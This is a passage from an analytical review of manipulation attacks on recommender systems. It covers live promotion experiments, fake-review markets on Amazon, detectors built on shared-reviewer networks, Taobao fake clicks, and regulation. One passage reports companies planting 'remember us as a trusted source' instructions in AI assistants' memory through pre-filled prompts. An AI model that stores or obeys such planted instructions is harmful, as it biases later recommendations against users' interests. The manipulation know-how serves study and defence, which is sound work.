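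After three weeks, each promoted YouTube video appeared in the suggestion lists of more than 200 other videos on average. Those videos had over 600,000 views in total, but these were past views, so probably far fewer people saw the promoted video. On Yelp, each promoted restaurant appeared in the lists of more than 20 others. On LinkedIn, each promoted person appeared in about 15 additional lists.

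The paper also includes a simulation with 100,000 items, which allows a rare comparison between laboratory and live results. When the simulated attacker knew the view counts and recommendation lists that YouTube made public, nearly 100% of attempts to enter another item's list succeeded. On YouTube itself, slightly more than half did. The simulation therefore substantially overestimated the attack's success, even though it modelled the same kind of recommender.

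Both the simulation and the live tests suggest that hiding view counts helps limit attacks. Simulated attackers who could see only the recommendation lists had about a third of the effect of those who knew everything. On eBay, which didn't show view counts, a smaller share of attempts succeeded than on YouTube. But the two services differ in many other ways, which may also explain the gap.

The live tests also revealed rules that the simulation didn't include:

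- eBay gave much more weight to visits from registered users than to anonymous ones, so the researchers needed accounts.
- Amazon showed the list based on views only for products with few recent sales. Once a product sold more, Amazon replaced the list with one based on purchases, which false visits couldn't change.
- Some places in Yelp's lists never changed during the attack, perhaps because businesses had paid for them or because Yelp also used reviews.
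- On all the services, recommendation lists took a day or two to respond.

Amazon's rule is the most direct evidence on whether extra data helps. Purchases protected Amazon's recommendations because they replaced views in the list. If Amazon had combined purchases and views, false visits might still have had some influence. None of the five tests falsified two kinds of data at once, so they don't show whether coordinated attacks such as VENOMREC would work on a live service.

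A demotion counted as successful if the target disappeared from another item's list, but such lists also change on their own, so some of the reported successes may have had other causes. In the Amazon experiment, the researchers excluded items that lost their view-based list during the experiment, which could have made the results look more stable than they were.

Yang and colleagues limited the scale of the tests, reported the attacks to the services and confirmed that their research was exempt from review by an ethics board. They acknowledged that they knew of no way to get these results without affecting real recommendations. For three weeks, some people saw items the researchers had promoted, and 20 items on each service could have lost visitors without their owners knowing.

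### A surrogate trained on live data

In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang and colleagues tested their attacks on public datasets for ethical reasons. The paper is sometimes mistaken for another live test because they trained their surrogate model on recommendations collected from Airbnb, Amazon, NetEase Music and MovieLens, but they didn't attack any of these services.

The surrogate often reproduced the services' recommendations well. For Airbnb listings in Manhattan, 97% of its top ten recommendations matched the real ones. For a sample of 50,000 products from all of Amazon, 74% did, although the sample was only about 0.014% of the catalogue. However, the test items came from the same collection as the training data, so the surrogate may partly have been repeating lists from its training data.

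Reproducing current recommendations is also easier than predicting how they will respond to false data. A surrogate model could match every recommendation list on Amazon, but that would not reveal whether Amazon ignores certain visits or switches to purchase data when sales rise. The live experiment therefore supports the claim that outsiders can learn which items a platform treats as similar, but not that an attack planned with such a model would work there.

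Collecting data from a running service can affect it even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues limited themselves to four requests a minute and replaced item names with codes, but on MovieLens they had to rate films repeatedly to obtain recommendations, which added artificial ratings to the service.

### Why there are so few live tests

The live attacks of 2013 and 2017 are old, and current systems may react very differently. Xing and colleagues, for example, planned their YouTube test around a description of the recommender published in 2010. The 2025 test of bought interactions on seven platforms shows how easily false data gets in, but not how far it moves an item up the rankings.

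Researchers have good reasons not to repeat the older tests. Promoting one seller's product can take sales from another, and neither the sellers nor the buyers have agreed to take part. Some effects may outlast the experiment, because genuine clicks on a promoted item enter the training data and stay there even after the false clicks are removed. An outside researcher usually can't remove either set of clicks. Creating fake accounts also commonly breaks a platform's rules, so researchers risk losing their access.

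Platforms could avoid most of these problems by testing attacks on a copy of their own recommender. The copy would receive the same genuine data as the live system and retrain on the same schedule, but only the researchers would see its recommendations. They could add false clicks, social ties and descriptions separately and then together, to measure directly whether each extra source helps the platform or the attacker. A second copy without the false data would show how much the rankings change without an attack. The test couldn't show how users would respond to the promoted items, because no users would see the altered lists.

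## Manipulation observed on commercial platforms, and the response of regulators

Sellers and others already manipulate commercial platforms, so researchers can study false data without creating any. They can watch people buy it or look for traces of it in public records. But they usually can't see how the platform would have ranked the same items without the false data.

### Reviews bought through Facebook

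In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. On an average day in 2020 they found about 23 groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews, although some people belonged to several groups. From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked requests more or less at random and traced them to about 1,500 products. The researchers then tracked these products' ratings, sales and search positions and compared them with those of 2,714 competing products.

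A recruited reviewer searches Amazon for keywords that the seller supplies, buys the product, waits about ten days and posts a five-star review, ideally a long one with photos. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also pays a commission, which averages $6.24. Each reviewer therefore falsifies several data sources: searches, clicks, purchases, ratings, review text and images.

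This weakens two of the defences discussed earlier. Counting only purchases doesn't stop these campaigns, because the recruits place real orders from accounts with real histories. Comparing reviews with payments and returns wouldn't reveal much either, since recruits pay Amazon in full and have no reason to return the product.

A review of this kind costs far more than a bought like. Let P be the price and λ the share of it that remains after production costs. Sales tax, PayPal's fee and an Amazon commission of 8% together take about 17.5% of the price, so a review without an extra payment costs P(1.175 − λ). Each additional genuine sale earns P(λ − 0.08). The seller breaks even when the review brings in

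(1.175 − λ) / (λ − 0.08)

extra sales. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, λ is 0.4, so the review costs about $19 and pays for itself after 2.4 sales. If the product costs $20 to make, it takes 8.1. The incentive is strongest for goods that are cheap to produce relative to their price. The same arithmetic may explain why the researchers saw sellers buying only positive reviews, since attacking a competitor this way means paying the full price of the competitor's product.

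Few of these products were new or badly rated, whereas laboratory attacks often promote items with almost no history. The median product was about five months old and had 4.5 stars. The next table shows how the products changed after the first observed request, relative to the competitors. The percentages are converted from the published logarithmic estimates. A lower number is better for sales rank and search position.

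| Outcome | First two weeks | Next few weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating in new reviews | +0.11 stars | No clear change |
| New reviews per week | +56% | +38% |
| Sales rank | −23% | −22% |
| Search position | −34% | −35% |
| Share of products with sponsored listings | +4 points | +6 points |

A product in 60th place in the search results would move to about 40th. Most of this improvement remained two months after sellers stopped recruiting, even though sales had fallen. The change in Amazon's search ranking was measured, but its cause is less certain because sellers also advertised more and cut prices slightly during the campaigns. The effect on personalised recommendations, which differ from search results, remains unknown.

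To isolate the effect on sales, He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020. Sellers of 74 products happened to start recruiting reviewers around that time, and their review counts didn't grow as usual. Their sales rank worsened by about 22%, while that of products promoted at other times improved by about 16%. The second group's rank number therefore fell about 31% relative to the first group's. The paper gives the reduction as 45.5%, which is the same gap measured in the opposite direction. This is good evidence that fake reviews increase sales, but it doesn't show how many of the extra buyers trusted the reviews and how many simply saw the product higher in the search results.

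Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products in the study, but deletion took more than 100 days on average, while half the campaigns lasted six days or less. After the campaigns ended, the share of one-star reviews rose as genuine buyers, who had already paid for the products, partly corrected the ratings. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruitment began, that share exceeded 20% two months after recruitment stopped.

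### Products that share reviewers

Sellers who recruit reviewers through the same groups draw on the same people, so their products have more reviewers in common than unrelated products normally do. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, linked products that shared reviewers and looked for tightly connected groups. One of their measures, the clustering coefficient, is the share of pairs of a product's neighbours that are linked to each other. If a humidifier shares reviewers with four products, those four form six pairs. If five of those pairs also share reviewers, the coefficient is 5/6, or 0.83. Another measure, eigenvector centrality, is high for products whose neighbours are themselves well connected.

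The researchers trained a detector on 80% of the products from the Facebook study and their competitors, then tested it on the rest.

| Information used | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Network of shared reviewers | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 75% | 14% |
| Review text | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 34% | 21% |
| All of these | 83% | 12% |

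The network was only slightly more informative than the metadata, but it is probably harder to disguise. A seller can ask for varied wording and spread reviews over time, but cannot control which other products the recruits review. Recruiting from a larger pool would help the seller, though it would require finding people outside the established groups.

Sellers had bought reviews for more than a third of the products in this test. In a shop where they had done so for only 5% of products, nearly three-quarters of even the best detector's alarms would be false. He et al. suggest lowering suspected products in the search results instead of banning their sellers, partly because bans would encourage sellers to buy fake reviews for their competitors' products. Lowering products in the results creates the same incentive, though with less at stake.

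They also sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups without using labels. Two groups containing 3.4% of the products held about 70% of those the trained detector flagged as review buyers. However, the detector relies heavily on the same network measures used to form the groups, so the overlap isn't independent confirmation.

### Why nobody knows the true rate

The UK government commissioned Alma Economics' *Fake online reviews research* (2023), which estimated that 11% to 15% of reviews in three product categories were fake. Alma Economics trained a detector on the Facebook data and applied it to 2.1 million reviews from nine platforms. In the Amazon reviews, which end in 2018, the detector flagged 11.1% for home and kitchen products, 11.5% for sports and outdoor goods and 12.9% for electronics. The 15% figure includes the other eight platforms, where it flagged between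 33% and 46% of reviews. Alma Economics advises much more caution about the results for those eight because it had far less data on them.

The detector's reported accuracy also looks too high. Using only network features, it classified 99.97% of test reviews correctly, compared with 82% of products in the 2022 study. Alma Economics divided the data by review, so reviews of the same product could appear in both the training set and the test set. Every review of a product has the same network features, so the detector could probably score well by identifying products from the training set. The Facebook data also show which products' sellers bought reviews, but not which reviews they bought.

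Other estimates measure different things. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026) looked for recruited reviewers in public data and found 92.2% of those already known from independent observation. In Amazon reviews from 2023, it linked nearly a fifth of five-star reviews, and about an eighth of those from verified purchases, to patterns of coordinated recruitment. IET's *Amazon commits to clamping down on fake reviews in the UK* cites a 2020 estimate that 30% to 40% of reviews in some Amazon categories were suspicious or fake. In a 2023 survey by Which?, the British consumer organisation, 10% of Amazon customers had been offered a reward for a five-star review, but this figure does not show how many accepted.

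The same share of flagged reviews can be consistent with very different amounts of fraud. Suppose a detector flags 12% of reviews. If it catches 80% of fake reviews and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, the true share of fake reviews is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 9%. If it catches 50% and wrongly flags 1%, the true share is 22%. Choosing between these estimates requires knowing how much fraud the detector misses, and the best-hidden fraud is the least likely to appear in any test set. A platform's count of deleted reviews is also ambiguous, since it can rise because fraud has increased or because detection has improved.

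Fake reviews can be numerous without having a large effect. In an experiment by Alma Economics, about 4,800 people in the UK chose between similar products in a simulated shop. Well-written fake reviews made people 3.1% more likely to choose a product, while clumsy ones made them 5.3% less likely. All the options had the same price and star rating, and the shop didn't rank products by their reviews. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of the review text, which may be much smaller than the combined effect of text, ratings and ranking.

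### Fake clicks on Taobao

On Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, groups of accounts click both a weak product and several popular ones so that the recommender treats the products as related. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*, called this the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack. It adds false interaction records, which create false links between items, as in the camera example earlier.

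Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms*, a study with co-authors at Alibaba, call the attack common on Taobao. Their detector finds dense groups in the network of customers and products by repeatedly removing customers who clicked fewer than α products and products that fewer than β customers clicked, until everything left meets both limits. For example, if α is 4 and β is 3, three fake accounts that each click the same three popular products and one weak one all remain, along with those products, while a shopper who clicked only two products is removed.

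Active genuine shoppers can also pass these limits, so the detector tries many values of α and β, groups customers by behaviour, and learns from whatever labelled examples of fraud the platform has. Yu and colleagues report an improvement of at least 13.83% over existing methods in the F1 score, which combines the share of fraud caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

This is strong evidence that fraudsters try to exploit item links on a large commercial platform. But the detection score doesn't measure how far the clicks moved a product up users' recommendations. That effect is inferred from the purpose of the clicks, although the 2017 live tests of false joint visits make it plausible.

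### Streams, videos and assistants

Fraudsters can falsify interaction records for money without trying to influence recommendations. A US indictment from September 2024 alleged that a musician used automated accounts to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collected more than $10 million in royalties. At one point he calculated that 1,040 accounts could each play 636 songs a day, or about 661,000 plays a day. He allegedly spread the plays over many songs to avoid detection. If 100,000 songs shared those plays equally, each would get fewer than seven a day, which would do little to promote it. The false plays still enter the data that a music recommender learns from, but their effect on recommendations wasn't measured in this case.

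The streaming service Deezer reported in 2025 that up to 70% of plays of fully AI-generated tracks on its service were fraudulent. It excludes such tracks from its algorithmic recommendations, which limits any benefit from the false plays but also reduces exposure for honest musicians who generate entire tracks with AI.

Manipulation of video platforms can be politically motivated. According to intelligence documents that Romania's president declassified, about 25,000 TikTok accounts became highly active in support of a little-known candidate, Călin Georgescu, before the first round of the country's presidential election in November 2024. He won the round, and the constitutional court later annulled the election. The alleged manipulation used accounts, comments and other engagement. Outsiders could count videos and views, but they could not see what TikTok would have recommended without the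 coordinated activity. Influencers and genuine supporters also spread the videos, so outsiders could only infer the effect on the recommender.

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to try to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memory. Clicking a button opened an assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stored that instruction, it could favour the company in later, unrelated conversations. Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

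These attempts falsify the record of the user's own preferences, the same data source that the laboratory attacks on agent memory targeted. Microsoft's count shows that ordinary businesses were attempting this, but not what share of assistants stored the instruction or later changed a recommendation because of it. Microsoft had added protections to its own assistant, and the researchers could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour reported earlier.

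### Review bombing

In review bombing, many people post negative reviews of one product within a short time, often after someone has called for it online. This looks much like a demotion attack, but most of the accounts may belong to real people with sincere opinions.

One view is that platforms should discount such bursts of reviews because ratings are supposed to help other people choose. Someone who gives a game one star because of its developer's politics says little about whether another player would enjoy it. A small organised group can also outweigh a larger number of customers who don't post reviews. In 2019 Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, announced that a game's default review score would exclude bursts that its staff judged off-topic. The reviews remain visible, and users can choose to include them in the score.

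The opposing view is that coordinated criticism can still be true. Customers often learn about a problem at the same time, and protesting together may be the only way to get a company's attention. In May 2024, players of *Helldivers 2* posted some 200,000 negative reviews on Steam after Sony announced that they would have to link a PlayStation account, which wasn't available in many countries. Sony dropped the requirement within days. For players in those countries, the reviews contained important information about the game. A platform that earns money from sales also has a financial interest in which reviews it labels off-topic.

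Alma Economics defines a fake review as one that doesn't reflect a genuine experience and is designed to mislead consumers. An angry review from a player affected by the account requirement is therefore genuine, while one from someone who has never played the game but claims to have is fake. Checking purchases can identify many reviewers who never owned the product, but not the motives of those who did. Detectors that look for bursts or shared behaviour can't establish whether a review is genuine either. Steam shows reviews over time, which at least lets readers see that something happened and judge its relevance themselves, whereas they can't do this if a recommender has already reduced the item's score.

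### What the rules require

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews took effect in October 2024. It prohibits businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or haven't used the product, and from paying for reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative. The Facebook campaigns would clearly break the prohibition on conditional payment. A court can impose a civil penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation.

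The rule also covers buying or selling fake followers, views and likes when the buyer uses them to misrepresent their influence for commercial gain. Because this part concerns figures that the public uses to judge someone's influence on social media, false clicks used only by a shop's recommender seem to fall outside it, although general laws on deception or computer misuse may apply. The rule doesn't require platforms to verify reviews they merely host.

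In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has prohibited fake reviews and incentivised reviews that hide the incentive since April 2025. Anyone who publishes reviews must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove such reviews. The Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) *Fake reviews guidance* covers both submitting fake reviews and publishing reviews in a misleading way. The CMA expects publishers to assess the risk of fake reviews, look for them and act on what they find, but it doesn't prescribe a particular detector or an acceptable error rate.

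The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. In 2025 it obtained commitments from Amazon to improve its detection of fake reviews and to penalise the businesses and reviewers responsible. The commitments also cover sellers who attach a successful product's reviews to a different product. Those reviews may all be genuine, so a check on reviewers alone would miss the manipulation. In 2026 the CMA opened investigations into suspected breaches of the review rules.

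EU consumer law requires businesses that display reviews to explain whether and how they make sure the reviewers have used or bought the product. A business can't claim that its reviews come from real customers unless it has taken reasonable steps to check. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year how their services, including recommenders, contribute to systemic risks such as harm to elections or public health. The assessment must consider deliberate manipulation through fake accounts or automation. These platforms must then reduce the risks they find, for example by changing the recommender, and pay for an independent audit every year.

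These duties come closest to covering manipulation through any data source, but they leave the choice of checks to the platform. They also concern risks to society, so they would rarely apply to a seller who pushes one product above a rival. In December 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings to examine whether TikTok had adequately managed the election risks from coordinated manipulation of its recommender. Breaches of the Act can lead to fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

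Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request non-public data from these large platforms to study systemic risks. With records of which accounts a platform removed and what it recommended before and after the removals, they could begin to measure effects that outsiders have so far had to infer.
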